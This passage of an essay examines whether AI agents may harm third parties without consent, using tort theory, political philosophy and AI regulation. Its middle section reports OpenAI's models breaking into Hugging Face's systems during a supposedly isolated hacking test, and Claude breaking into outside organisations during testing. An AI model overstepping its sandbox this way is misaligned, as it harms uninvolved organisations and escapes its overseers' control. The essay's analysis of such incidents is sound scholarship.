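In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguish three ways the law can protect a right. Under a property rule, others may take what the right protects only if its holder agrees to the price. Under a liability rule, they may take it without the holder's agreement but must pay a price that a court or other public body sets. If a right is inalienable, as with the right to vote, its holder may not sell it.

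Both rules can protect the same house. Under the property rule, a family who want to buy it need the owner's consent, but under the liability rule, a government that needs the land for a road can usually take it without consent and pay what a valuer thinks it is worth. Calabresi and Melamed thought liability rules are most useful where bargaining would cost too much, as with car accidents, since drivers cannot negotiate beforehand with everyone they might hit.

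A New York appeal court chose a liability rule in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970). Dust and vibration from a cement plant were damaging nearby properties, and the trial court had put the permanent damage at $185,000. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. The appeal court let it keep running if it paid the neighbours for the permanent damage. The majority's economic reasoning was persuasive, but the neighbours had not agreed to sell. One judge dissented, arguing that the ruling in effect licensed a continuing wrong.

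### The night delivery in numbers

The choice of rule affects both whether the five o'clock van comes and who pays for the lost sleep. Suppose the early slot is worth £60 to the householder and £40 to the haulier, and each neighbour whom the van wakes loses £15. If it wakes four neighbours, they lose £60 in total and the delivery produces a net gain of £40. If it wakes ten, they lose £150 and the delivery produces a net loss of £50. The householder and the haulier consent in both cases, so their agreement doesn't show whether the delivery is worth making.

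| Rule | Four neighbours | Ten neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours have no right to quiet | Van comes; neighbours lose £60 | Van comes; neighbours lose £150 |
| Liability rule, accurate damages | Van comes; neighbours receive £60 | No van; damages of £150 would exceed £100 |
| Property rule, asking is free | Van can come; £40 left to share | No van; £100 cannot cover £150 |
| Property rule, asking costs £12 each | No van; £48 exceeds the £40 surplus | No van |
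| Property rule, asking costs £1 each | Van can come; £36 left to share | No van |

In the first row, the neighbours do not pay to keep the van away, but Ronald Coase pointed out in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that they might. If bargaining costs nothing, the ten neighbours could offer £11 each for a later delivery. The householder and the haulier would accept, because the total of £110 is more than the slot is worth to them together. Coase argued that such bargaining leads to the most valuable arrangement whoever has the right, but without a right to quiet, the neighbours have to pay £11 each for a night's sleep.

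The liability rule works well in the table because the damages are accurate. If a court set them at £8 per neighbour, the householder and the haulier would go ahead, pay the ten neighbours £80 and keep £20, leaving the neighbours £70 worse off in total. In practice, hardly anyone sues over £15. Unless claiming costs very little, a liability rule for small harms gives much the same result as having no right.

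The property rule has the opposite weakness. When asking costs £12 a neighbour, that expense prevents a delivery that could have left everyone better off. With four neighbours, a deal is possible only if asking costs less than £10 each.

### Agents that ask the neighbours

AI agents might make it practical to ask bystanders for consent. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, proposed that agents could bargain on people's behalf over harms that are now too small or widely spread to negotiate over. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Peyman Shahidi and co-authors examined more generally how agents could make it cheaper to search, negotiate and enforce contracts.

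On the street, each neighbour might tell an agent roughly how much avoiding an early waking is worth to them. The haulier's agent sends the four agents an offer the evening before, and they answer within seconds, so nobody has to get up to be asked. If asking costs £1 per neighbour and all six people share the remaining £36 equally, each neighbour receives £21 for a £15 loss, and the householder and the haulier gain £6 each. With ten neighbours, the agents find that no price works, so the van comes at nine.

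Buying consent is attractive because it would make the consent defence true instead of replacing it. The neighbours would become counterparts who had agreed to the harm and could have refused it. It also avoids part of the difficulty with Rob Pike's email, since an agent can handle a request that would have annoyed its user.

However, an agent can waive only what its user has authorised it to waive. If a neighbour's phone came with an agent that accepts any offer over £10, and she has never seen the setting, the agent's agreement with the haulier hardly counts as her consent. Requests for consent may also become more expensive. Shahidi and co-authors warned that agents can cause congestion, and if every haulier sends offers to every street, somebody has to pay for sorting through them.

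### What cheap bargaining leaves unsolved

Under a property rule, each neighbour can stop the delivery, so each can try to take most of the surplus, which is £96 after the £4 cost of asking. If three neighbours accept £15 each, the fourth can hold out for up to £51. If two demand £40 each and the other two £15 each, the total is £110 and the deal fails, although all four could have gained. Agents instructed to get the best price may hold out more often than people who have to see their neighbours regularly.

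The haulier's agent could offer everyone £20, on condition that all four accept by midnight. A bluffing neighbour would then lose £5 by refusing. But a neighbour with a new baby, who really would lose £25, would refuse, and the delivery would fail even though it was still worth making. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that this is a general problem. Under fairly broad conditions, if everyone affected has a veto and only they know how much they would lose from a project, the chance of agreement falls towards zero as the group grows, even if sending offers is free. A majority vote would avoid the problem, but the outvoted neighbours would not have consented.

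Another objection is that payment can steer harm towards poorer people, because they may accept less for it. A cleaner who is short of money may accept £5 to be woken, while a surgeon in the next street asks for £80. Hauliers' agents would then send their vans past the cleaner's window every morning. She has agreed each time and may prefer the money, so banning the payments could make her worse off. But she accepts £5 because she is poor, and the low price is therefore not good evidence that she minds the noise less. Limiting early deliveries in any one street would protect her while still letting her sell a few mornings. People could also get a poor deal because they have a worse agent, as some sellers did in Anthropic's office market.

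Money cannot repair some harms. If the noise makes a frail man stumble on the stairs and he dies, neither £15 nor any larger sum could compensate him. Privacy is hard to protect even under a property rule. The lettings company could not ask the woman for permission to infer that she was leaving her husband without first making the inference, and the request itself might give her away.

Payment may also weaken people's sense that they owe one another consideration. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa, some of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. A haulier who pays for early mornings may similarly stop trying to keep the noise down. But nobody had asked the day-care staff whether they would stay late for that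 price, whereas neighbours who can refuse can ask for more or insist that the driver turn off the engine.

Easy bargaining is therefore most promising for small, foreseeable harms to a few people whom the agents can identify. It cannot cover the bus driver or anyone else harmed at random by a mistake.

### Negligence and strict liability

For such accidents, the law has to decide who pays. Under negligence, people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they pay even if they were careful. In *Vincent*, a careful company had to pay for damage it caused deliberately, while the cricket club in *Bolton* did not have to pay for an accident it had no duty to prevent. The question is whether the law should treat an AI agent's accidents more like the dock damage in *Vincent*.

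Negligence and strict liability both encourage the company whose agent reports suspicious payments to buy the £200,000 identity check, because without it the company would owe £500,000 over a million reports. Even with the check, ten people lose access to their money. Under negligence they bear the remaining £50,000 of harm themselves, while under strict liability the company pays for it.

That £50,000 comes to 5p a report, which the company could add to the price. A user who gains £30 from a report would hardly notice, but one who gains only 3p would stop sending them. That seems right, since each report does 5p of expected harm. Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that negligence gives people a reason to be careful but not to consider whether they are doing too much of a risky activity, while strict liability gives them a reason to do both.

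Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents pose to third parties. The bus driver's case suggests it is not, because she gains little from the reports, cannot protect herself against them and did nothing to cause the mistake. The best argument for keeping negligence is that strict liability could deter small developers from offering useful agents, because one bad accident might ruin them. Insurance would help, though insurers may struggle to price risks from systems that change every few months.

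The user and the company may both have contributed to a harm. It makes sense for the company to pay for mistakes it could have prevented through better design, such as confusing two people with the same name, and for users to pay if they give an agent false information. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a California law in force since January 2026 prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". This is not strict liability, because the person suing must still prove the rest of the case.

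### Finding the owner

None of these rules helps a victim who cannot find out whose agent did the damage. Scott Shambaugh learned about his attacker's operator only because the operator came forward, and the operator stayed anonymous. A website's owner may see only what looks like an ordinary browser. The rejected rental applicant would not even know that an agent was involved.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and co-authors, 2024) proposes giving AI systems identifiers, which could help people who deal with a system to learn about it and investigate incidents. A number plate similarly lets an injured pedestrian find a car's keeper without every driver having to display a name and address. An agent's provider could keep the user's name private unless a court asked for it, which would protect, for instance, a tenant who has an agent check a landlord's record.

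People who mean to do harm will leave the identifier off, just as some drivers use false plates. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which is funded by insurers, compensates people injured by drivers who can't be traced, such as those in hit-and-runs. A small charge on the companies that provide agents could pay for a similar fund. Claims would be hard to check, because a frozen account or a lost flat leaves less evidence of its cause than a broken leg does.

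Even the owner of an AI agent may not know at first that it caused harm. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The public learned only several days later that the AI was OpenAI's.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking abilities. The test was supposed to be isolated, and Hugging Face was not part of it. According to OpenAI, the models were looking for solutions to the test's problems.

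The consent defence fails here because OpenAI could consent to a test on its own computers but not on another company's. Necessity is no defence either, because the only possible gain was a better test result.

OpenAI did not try to defend the incident. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) stated that it "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot". The paper acknowledged that the test had lacked safeguards used in OpenAI's public products, and that staff had missed early signs of trouble. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its tests, extended its monitoring, and began training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. At that point it was still holding back its largest planned training run.

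Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the details and provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The computing power would go beyond repairing the damage to one company and help address Nozick's problem of fear, since other organisations now have reason to worry about a similar attack and spend money on preventing one.

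The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, not Hugging Face, filed the first lawsuit over the incident. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quoted its argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". According to Bot Mutiny, the non-profit asked for court orders against unauthorised access and did not seek damages. In effect, it asked the court to enforce a property rule, under which OpenAI would need permission and could not just pay for each break-in. To show that it had been injured, the non-profit said that its staff had diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief people about the incident. That is a fairly indirect injury, and Hugging Face would have been the more obvious plaintiff. OpenAI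 called the suit "completely without merit".

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of misleading people about its testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The complaint also alleges that some agents reached other organisations' employee records, including names, birth dates and addresses. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory faces. That may be a reason to sue other laboratories too, but it does not address the grievance of the people whose records the agents allegedly reached.

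California wants an injunction, fines of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of OpenAI's gains. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. That cost is a stronger basis for a public lawsuit than the damage to Hugging Face alone, because Hugging Face could forgive OpenAI or settle with it, but not on behalf of everyone else who had to strengthen their defences. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that it had joined a group of 15 that want OpenAI to explain what happened.

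In October the European Commission's AI Office asked for more information from OpenAI and from Anthropic, whose model Claude had broken into three outside organisations during testing. It had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies and might open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

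The companies may be covered by the research exemption in the EU's AI Act, because both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. Exempting research that stays inside a laboratory makes sense because such research affects few people who have not agreed to it. That reason no longer applies once a model under test has broken into another organisation's systems.

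## Whether law can stand in for consent

If the AI Act's research exemption covers OpenAI and Anthropic, each company could say that European lawmakers had considered tests like its own and chosen to allow them. People who deploy ordinary agents can often say something similar, since much of what agents do to outsiders is legal. The defence is that a legitimate law can permit a harm on everyone's behalf, even if the outsiders never agreed to it or would have refused.

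### The case for public authority

Suppose the people on a street have to settle its delivery hours without any law. A baker needs flour at four in the morning, a nurse who works nights wants quiet until two in the afternoon, and a couple with a new baby would prefer no vans at all. Each has a reasonable case, but if they all act on their own views, the baker will unload at four and the nurse will block the road at noon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* reports Thomas Christiano's view that such disputes persist among people of good will because they have different talents and backgrounds, are biased about their own interests, and make mistakes. Anyone who acts on their own judgement of what is fair will therefore seem unfair to somebody else.

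A council can end the dispute by setting an hour, and its rule seems to bind the nurse even if she voted against it. John Rawls gave a reason in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He held that everyone has a natural duty to support and comply with "just institutions that exist and apply to us". The duty is natural in that people have it without promising or doing anything else to acquire it.

Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, defended this idea and added that the institution must be just, able to do its job, and legitimate, meaning that there is a good reason to recognise it instead of a rival. Popular support can be such a reason, and a majority is enough because the support serves to pick out one institution. A theory that bases the duty to obey on consent would require each person to agree.

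Applied to an AI agent, the argument runs:

1. People who live near one another disagree in good faith about what they owe each other, and need common rules to avoid conflict.
2. If a just, effective and legitimate body makes those rules, they bind the people they apply to, whether or not those people agreed.
3. The rules permit the harm that the agent did.
4. So the agent's principal had public authority for the harm, and the person harmed has no complaint.

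This is a better argument than the one from tacit consent, because nobody has to pretend that the neighbours accepted early vans by moving to the street. It can also cover people nobody could have asked, such as the bus driver whose account was frozen because of a mistaken report. A council that sets delivery hours is supposed to consider the neighbours, unlike the two agents that arranged the van.

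### Whose claims a law exists to settle

To explain why a New Zealander owes more to New Zealand's laws than to equally just French ones, Waldron starts with the example of a father called Hobbes, who divides a cake equally among his five children. Calvin, the boy next door, points out that a rule of equal shares for everyone would give him a slice too. Hobbes answers that the rule covers only his own children. This limit may be fair, for example if the neighbours have already served cake to their children.

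A country's laws can have a limited range in the same way. Waldron calls a person an insider to an institution if part of its purpose is to do justice to their claims among the others it deals with. Insiders must accept its decisions. Everyone else must only avoid undermining it. For example, a Frenchman need not pay New Zealand's taxes but must not bribe its judges.

A law can take into account the interests of bystanders to a practice. The neighbours had no part in the furniture delivery, but a council's noise rules exist partly to deal fairly with their claim to sleep. Those rules therefore provide a much better justification to the neighbours than the haulier's contract does.

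Law is a weaker substitute for consent when the people affected live abroad. Suppose a company in Ohio runs an agent that slows down a library's website in Nairobi, and American law permits this. On Waldron's account, the librarian must not sabotage American courts, but she has no duty to accept an American decision about how slow her site may become if that decision was made without considering her readers. Waldron allowed that a court in one country may properly decide a dispute involving a foreigner, who should then accept a just decision, but few libraries will sue overseas over a few hours of slow service.

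Waldron also admitted, in a footnote, that people outside an institution's range may sometimes justly demand to be included. His example was a Bangladeshi who interferes with a rich country's system of distribution to bring about a fair global one, and he thought there might be no moral basis for condemning this. His theory therefore gives little support to a company that runs its agents from whichever country has the loosest rules.

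Future people are in a similar position. If an agent publishes a family's history of hereditary illness, it may harm grandchildren who are not yet born. Legislators can consider those grandchildren's interests, but the grandchildren cannot vote them out if they don't.

### Duties to institutions that nobody joined

A. John Simmons denied that an institution can acquire a claim on people merely by being just. In his 1979 book, he imagined some people in Montana who set up an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers. It uses members' dues to circulate papers, create jobs and pay unemployment benefits, and does all of this with strict justice. It then expands eastward and writes to Simmons asking for his dues. Simmons thought he would owe it nothing, since people cannot force an institution on him, however just it is.

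Waldron replied that the Institute is just only in how it handles its money, and that justice does not require anybody to fund philosophers. He then supposed that the people in Montana had instead set up an institute for the homeless, that the homeless were entitled to more help than they were getting, and that no other body was providing it. He thought people might then have to send a cheque. He admitted that this conclusion was uncomfortable, but his distinction between the two institutes seems right. A street needs some rule about when vans may wake people, but an AI company's own rules for its agents are closer to the philosophers' institute, and a stranger has no duty to accept them.

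Simmons's later essay *Political Obligation and Authority* raises a different objection. If justice is what matters, then Sweden's just institutions deserve an American's support as much as America's do, so a general duty of justice cannot explain a special tie to one's own state. Waldron answered that only one's own state exists to settle one's own claims. Simmons also argued that, under a related theory, a liberal democracy that annexed another by force would acquire a right to obedience as soon as it gave the new citizens full rights. That result is hard to accept. Waldron's condition of legitimacy might avoid it, since most of the annexed people would presumably prefer their old government, but his theory would then rely on their preferences more than it first seems to.

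Even if Waldron is right, his conclusion is only that the neighbours must put up with the council's decision and not block the van. Whether the van wrongs them is a separate question, but the last step of the argument for public authority conflates the two. In Plato's *Crito*, which Simmons discusses, Socrates refuses to escape from prison because he thinks he ought to accept the Athenian court's sentence, even though he regards it as unjust. He imagines the Laws of Athens telling him that he will die "wronged not by us the laws but by men". If his position is coherent, a person can have a duty to accept a lawful decision and still have a complaint against the people who used the law to harm them.

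### What a rule-maker may allow

Applbaum argued that institutions ordinarily cannot make an otherwise wrong act morally permissible. His main example was Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Sanson served Louis XVI for years, then served the Revolution, which had him execute the king. He went on to execute the members of each defeated faction. He had official authority every time, so his authority is no basis for deciding which of the killings, if any, were justified.

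A good legislature may also have good reasons to permit bad behaviour. Applbaum observed that "actions that are not wrong to allow might be wrong to do". Few people would want a law against mocking a widow at her husband's funeral, because police who enforced good manners would do more harm than the occasional lout, but the lout still wrongs the widow. Similarly, a council may decline to regulate dawn deliveries because it cannot afford inspectors, and that decision does not help justify the haulier's conduct. The haulier's case is weaker still if hauliers lobbied for it, as Arista did in Roland for a law on dumping poisons.

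Applbaum needs the word "ordinarily" because law sometimes changes what people owe each other. Driving on the left in Britain wrongs nobody, but only because a rule and a habit make it safe. Tunick (1998), in *The Scope of Our Natural Duties*, separated conventions like this from crimes such as murder and theft, which are wrong whether or not a law forbids them. He was writing about reasons to obey the law, and thought that a visitor's reason to follow the local driving rule was mainly prudential. That seems too weak, since a driver on the wrong side endangers everyone coming the other way. But his distinction also applies to what the law permits. A fair law can settle a question that morality leaves open, such as the exact hour at which vans may start work. But an act that is wrong anyway, such as the lie the debt collector's agent told the debtor's sister, does not become right because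 the law fails to forbid it. Applbaum likewise thought that the gap between what an institution may allow and what a person may do is widest for deceit and coercion.

Law also lags behind new conduct. Legislators who didn't restrict dawn deliveries may have assumed that they would stay rare, because somebody had to arrange each one by telephone. If agents now fill every empty slot before sunrise, the deliveries are still legal, but nobody with public authority has considered them at that scale. General laws, such as those on negligence and nuisance, still apply to new machines, so an agent's principal can't treat the lack of a law about AI as permission. But those laws usually operate after the harm, and only if someone sues or complains.

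### A limit on night flights

Some laws limit how much harm others may do to outsiders without requiring the outsiders' consent. Under rules that run until October 2028, the British government allows Heathrow Airport 5,800 flights a year, or about 16 a night, between 11.30pm and 6am, with some exemptions. People under the flight path have not agreed to these flights, and airlines don't need their agreement.

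A cap controls harm that adds up over many acts better than a test that judges each act separately, because an airport with a cap has to stop at a fixed number of flights, however little one more would matter. A council could likewise cap early deliveries on a street at two a week, and hauliers' agents could check how many were left before making an offer.

People who live near Heathrow can still ask whether a cap of 16 flights a night is fair. The government had to weigh their sleep against the value of the flights, and it may have misjudged the balance. Even if the cap is fair, it only makes the flights within it legal, and an airline could still have a poor reason for running a particular one.

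### Consent to an artificial voice

American telephone law goes further than a cap by requiring some callers to get outsiders' consent. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which is responsible for the rules under the Act, confirmed that the restriction covers voices generated by AI. A caller who uses one therefore needs the prior express consent of the person called, unless there is an emergency or another exemption applies. Telemarketers need that consent in writing. According to Inside Global Tech (2024), the restriction still applies when a live person is on the line to control the artificial voice.

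This is a property rule, so a caller needs consent before ringing and cannot simply pay damages afterwards. The ruling is also partial evidence against the complaint that law lags behind new technology, since a 1991 statute turned out to cover one its drafters had never seen. The exemption for emergencies permits necessary calls, as when a monitoring agent rings the neighbour of a man who has collapsed.

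The ruling neither bans AI nor requires consent for text that an AI has written, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) pointed out. An American haulier's agent would normally need the neighbours' consent to ring their mobiles in an artificial voice and ask about a five o'clock delivery, but the ruling would not stop it from emailing them. The ruling's force in court is also less certain since *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act. Someone who sues over an AI voice may therefore have to argue again that the Act covers it.

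Refusing has become a little harder too. An earlier FCC rule would have let a person end all of a caller's robocalls and texts with one refusal, but it never took effect. The replacement rule, due on 25 November 2026, lets callers treat a refusal of one category of informational message as covering only that category (Gayed, 2026, *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect*). A customer can then stop payment reminders and still get fraud alerts, which many people would want. But callers may also name a single method of refusing, and someone who uses another may keep getting calls. Under Simmons's test for silence, allowing only one method is tolerable only if that method is reasonably easy.

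The Club for Growth, a conservative campaign group, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial voices on mobile phones without prior consent. It argued that the change would help groups reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, and that the present rules restrict free speech (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). Opponents cited a 2024 call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice suggested to thousands of New Hampshire voters that they skip the primary. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026), the National Consumer Law Center warned of more such imitations.

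The petition was still pending on 20 October 2026, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). The petition would replace the consent requirement with a limit on the number of calls and a way to opt out. Voters would have to refuse each caller after the first call, instead of being left alone until they agreed. The free-speech argument has some weight, since voters in a democracy should expect to hear from campaigns. But it supports calls by volunteers better than calls by software, because the number of volunteers limits how many calls people get.

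### A right to be told

A third kind of law gives people information or a way to complain, and leaves the harm to other rules. The EU's AI Act (2024) has several provisions for people who never chose to use an AI system. It classes some uses as high-risk, including hiring, assessing creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. A company that uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act can complain to the national authority, whether or not they are a customer.

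These rights would help the rental applicant whom a landlord's agent confused with a namesake. If the agent counted as a system for judging creditworthiness, the landlord would have to disclose its use, and the applicant could find the mistake. But the Act's rules for high-risk systems, originally due to start in August 2026, may be delayed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses like these.

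The right to an explanation also covers only the person the decision is about. The woman who applied for life insurance could ask the insurer for an explanation, but her brother, whose posts about his illness raised her premium, could not, because the insurer made no decision about him. Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives him more protection, since it generally requires a company that collects personal data from other sources to inform the person concerned. But there are exceptions, including one for cases where informing the person would take disproportionate effort.

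The Act's protection also has a range in Waldron's sense. It applies to affected people located in the EU, so a woman in Tunis whom a French company's agent turns down may be unable to rely on it. An explanation of exactly why a company harmed someone puts them in a much better position to object, but it does not mean they agreed to the harm.

### Whom Kolt would include

Kolt proposed inclusivity as one of three principles for governing AI agents, along with visibility and liability. Researchers have mostly asked how to make one agent reliably pursue one person's goals. He thought this too narrow, because an agent could do that perfectly and still harm other people. An agent that runs an online shop, for example, might charge some customers unfairly high prices or buy goods whose production badly damages the environment. He therefore wanted agents to take account of third parties whom their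 work harms, and of society at large.

Kolt looked to the law of agency for models. An agent may have several principals at once, and a trustee may have to deal impartially with several beneficiaries. Kolt noted that the usual solution to conflicts between principals, getting consent from all of them, would be highly impractical for a popular system with millions of principals. He left open whose interests AI agents should ultimately serve, including whether the companies that build them may expect some loyalty to their profits. His reasoning does not confine third parties to one country or generation, so the librarian in Nairobi and the unborn grandchildren would seem to be included.

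The comparison with trustees fits bystanders imperfectly, because a trust exists to benefit its beneficiaries, while nobody has asked the haulier's agent to act for the neighbours. If the agent counted their sleep as one of the interests it served, enough small savings for enough customers might outweigh it. The neighbours would be better protected if the agent treated their claims as limits on what it may do for its principal. Kolt's principle is compatible with such limits, and legislators could write them into law, but taking the neighbours' interests into account would still not give them a right to refuse.

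### The five o'clock van and the law

Suppose the council held a public meeting, heard from the baker, the nurse and the couple with the baby, and then allowed deliveries from five. The neighbours who lost the argument should not block the van or let down its tyres, and they can hardly call five an outrageous hour in itself. The council had to set some hour, and it listened to them first. In this case the law serves much of the purpose that their consent would have served.

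If the council has never considered the matter, the delivery may be equally legal, but the householder has a much weaker defence. London, for instance, restricts the roads that lorries over 18 tonnes may use at night. A furniture van is far lighter, so the scheme does not cover it, but that does not mean anyone decided the van's noise was acceptable.

The law did not require the householder to choose five o'clock in either case. The van could lawfully have come at nine for a little more money, and the crew could have switched off the engine. A council that permits early deliveries has not decided that each one is worth the lost sleep. It usually leaves that judgement to the people who book them, but when two agents make the booking, perhaps nobody makes it.

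If the council had banned deliveries before seven, the agreement between the householder and the haulier would not excuse an early delivery, and the neighbours could also complain that this haulier had broken a rule that other hauliers had kept. An emergency could still justify breaking the rule.

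## How AI agents are told to treat outsiders, and how they do

When two AI agents agree on a 5 a.m. delivery, the neighbours' sleep affects the decision only if at least one of the agents considers it. The householder and the haulier could tell their agents to do so, but people ordering a sofa don't usually think of it, so a lot depends on the companies that train the underlying models. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents about how they want their models to behave, and both documents cover people who have given the model no instructions.

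### The other party in a negotiation

Askell and colleagues give Claude three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users who talk to it. Anyone else in a conversation is a non-principal. If Claude translates for a tourist in a pharmacy, the tourist is a principal and the pharmacist is not. Claude should treat a non-principal's instructions, including any it finds in an email or on a web page, as information rather than orders.

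An AI agent should care about the wellbeing of outsiders. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party "but without representing their interests". An agent selling Arista's worthless painting could hold out for a high price, but it could not tell Bono that the painting was a lost masterpiece.

Claude's honesty rule covers anyone it interacts with and forbids even white lies, so it protects some bystanders as well as counterparts. A debt collector's agent that followed the rule would not pose as an old school friend to get an address from the debtor's sister. But the rule applies only to Claude's own statements. If the collector asked Claude to draft a letter telling the same lie for a human to sign, Claude would have to weigh the harm to the sister, which is a less definite standard.

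The neighbours have to rely on the guidance on harm, because the honesty rule cannot protect people nobody speaks to.

### A safety code or a sum

Askell and colleagues want Claude to do whatever is most beneficial when a user's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties. They compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others. The comparison doesn't quite fit the instruction, because a contractor who follows the fire code doesn't weigh the client's savings from leaving out a fire door against the harm to the tenants, as someone looking for the most beneficial outcome would have to.

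Most of the detailed guidance is about what Claude should weigh. It should consider how likely and how severe a harm is, how many people it affects, how much difference Claude's help makes, whether Claude causes the harm directly, how far Claude is responsible for it, how vulnerable the people involved are, and "whether consent was given". The example given for consent is a user who wants information that could harm only that user. The wording leaves open whose consent counts, but in the example the person consenting is the one at risk. Elsewhere, the user's autonomy covers decisions "within their own life and purview", which does not include decisions about the neighbours' sleep. The constitution is therefore at least consistent with the view that a principal cannot waive someone else's rights. But consent is only one of eight factors, and a large enough benefit can outweigh the lack of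 it.

The threshold also favours the principal. Claude should avoid actions whose risks, to people inside or outside the conversation, clearly outweigh their benefits. The proportionality test in research ethics instead requires the benefits to clearly outweigh the risks. The five o'clock slot was worth £100 to the householder and the haulier together, and each neighbour it woke lost £15. If it wakes seven people, they lose £105 in total. That is only £5 more than the benefit, which hardly counts as clearly outweighing it, so an agent using Claude's threshold could book the van. An agent looking for the most beneficial outcome would choose a later slot.

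Claude should hold itself to a higher standard when it acts on its own judgement than when it does what a principal explicitly requested. This matters a lot for agents with loose goals. The householder asked for the cheapest delivery, and the agent picked five o'clock. AI Village asked its agents for acts of kindness, and one chose to email Rob Pike. (That agent ran on Claude, though the email predates the January 2026 constitution.) The higher standard seems right, because otherwise a user could get harmful things done more easily by being vague.

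Askell and colleagues also don't want Claude to check in more than necessary on simple tasks, or to refuse reasonable requests by citing unlikely harms, so the agent may not need to ask before booking. They think an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. A sensible agent could avoid needless check-ins and still consider the neighbours by telling the user in one line that five is the cheapest slot, nine costs a little more, and a van at five will probably wake the street.

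Under its constitution, Claude should also take care over actions that are legal but moderately harmful to third parties, so an agent can't treat dawn deliveries as acceptable just because no law forbids them. Because many people send Claude similar requests, it should treat its answers as policies and imagine a thousand different users sending the same message. Suppose they all ask for the home address of a woman they name. Most may be old friends or couriers, but if one is a stalker, she has reason to object to a policy of giving out her address, and she isn't there to do so. According to the constitution, some tasks are too dangerous to help with even if only one user in a million would misuse the help.

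### OpenAI's rule on side effects

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. One example of an execution error in the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) is a model sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a person, which social media might then amplify. The precautions recommended in the Model Spec include controlling side effects. Four months later, an agent of unknown make treated Scott Shambaugh in a very similar way.

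The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it reorganises the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that another of the values, care, includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social norms. As written, the guidance covers neighbours affected by noise at five in the morning, because the noise is foreseeable and most streets have a norm against it.

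How firmly OpenAI's Model Spec covers outsiders depends on its chain of command, which determines which instructions take priority. OpenAI sets the root-level rules and nobody using the model can change them, but a user can explicitly override a user-level principle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the new version moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level to user level.

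Many side effects, such as a deleted file or an unexpected charge, fall on the user, who is entitled to accept them. But when a side effect would fall on a stranger, a user who overrides the principle removes a protection that exists partly for the stranger. In Hohfeld's terms, the user has no power over the stranger's claims, yet OpenAI has given the user a power over one of the rules that would have led the model to respect those claims.

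The change may not matter much in practice. Mowshowitz disliked it, but passed on a response from Claude Opus, Anthropic's model, that users could already do much the same. The root-level rules remain, including those on exposing private information and breaking the law, and they cover the worst cases. They deal less well with small, legal harms. For example, a householder who writes "take the cheapest slot and don't worry about side effects" breaks no law and exposes no private information.

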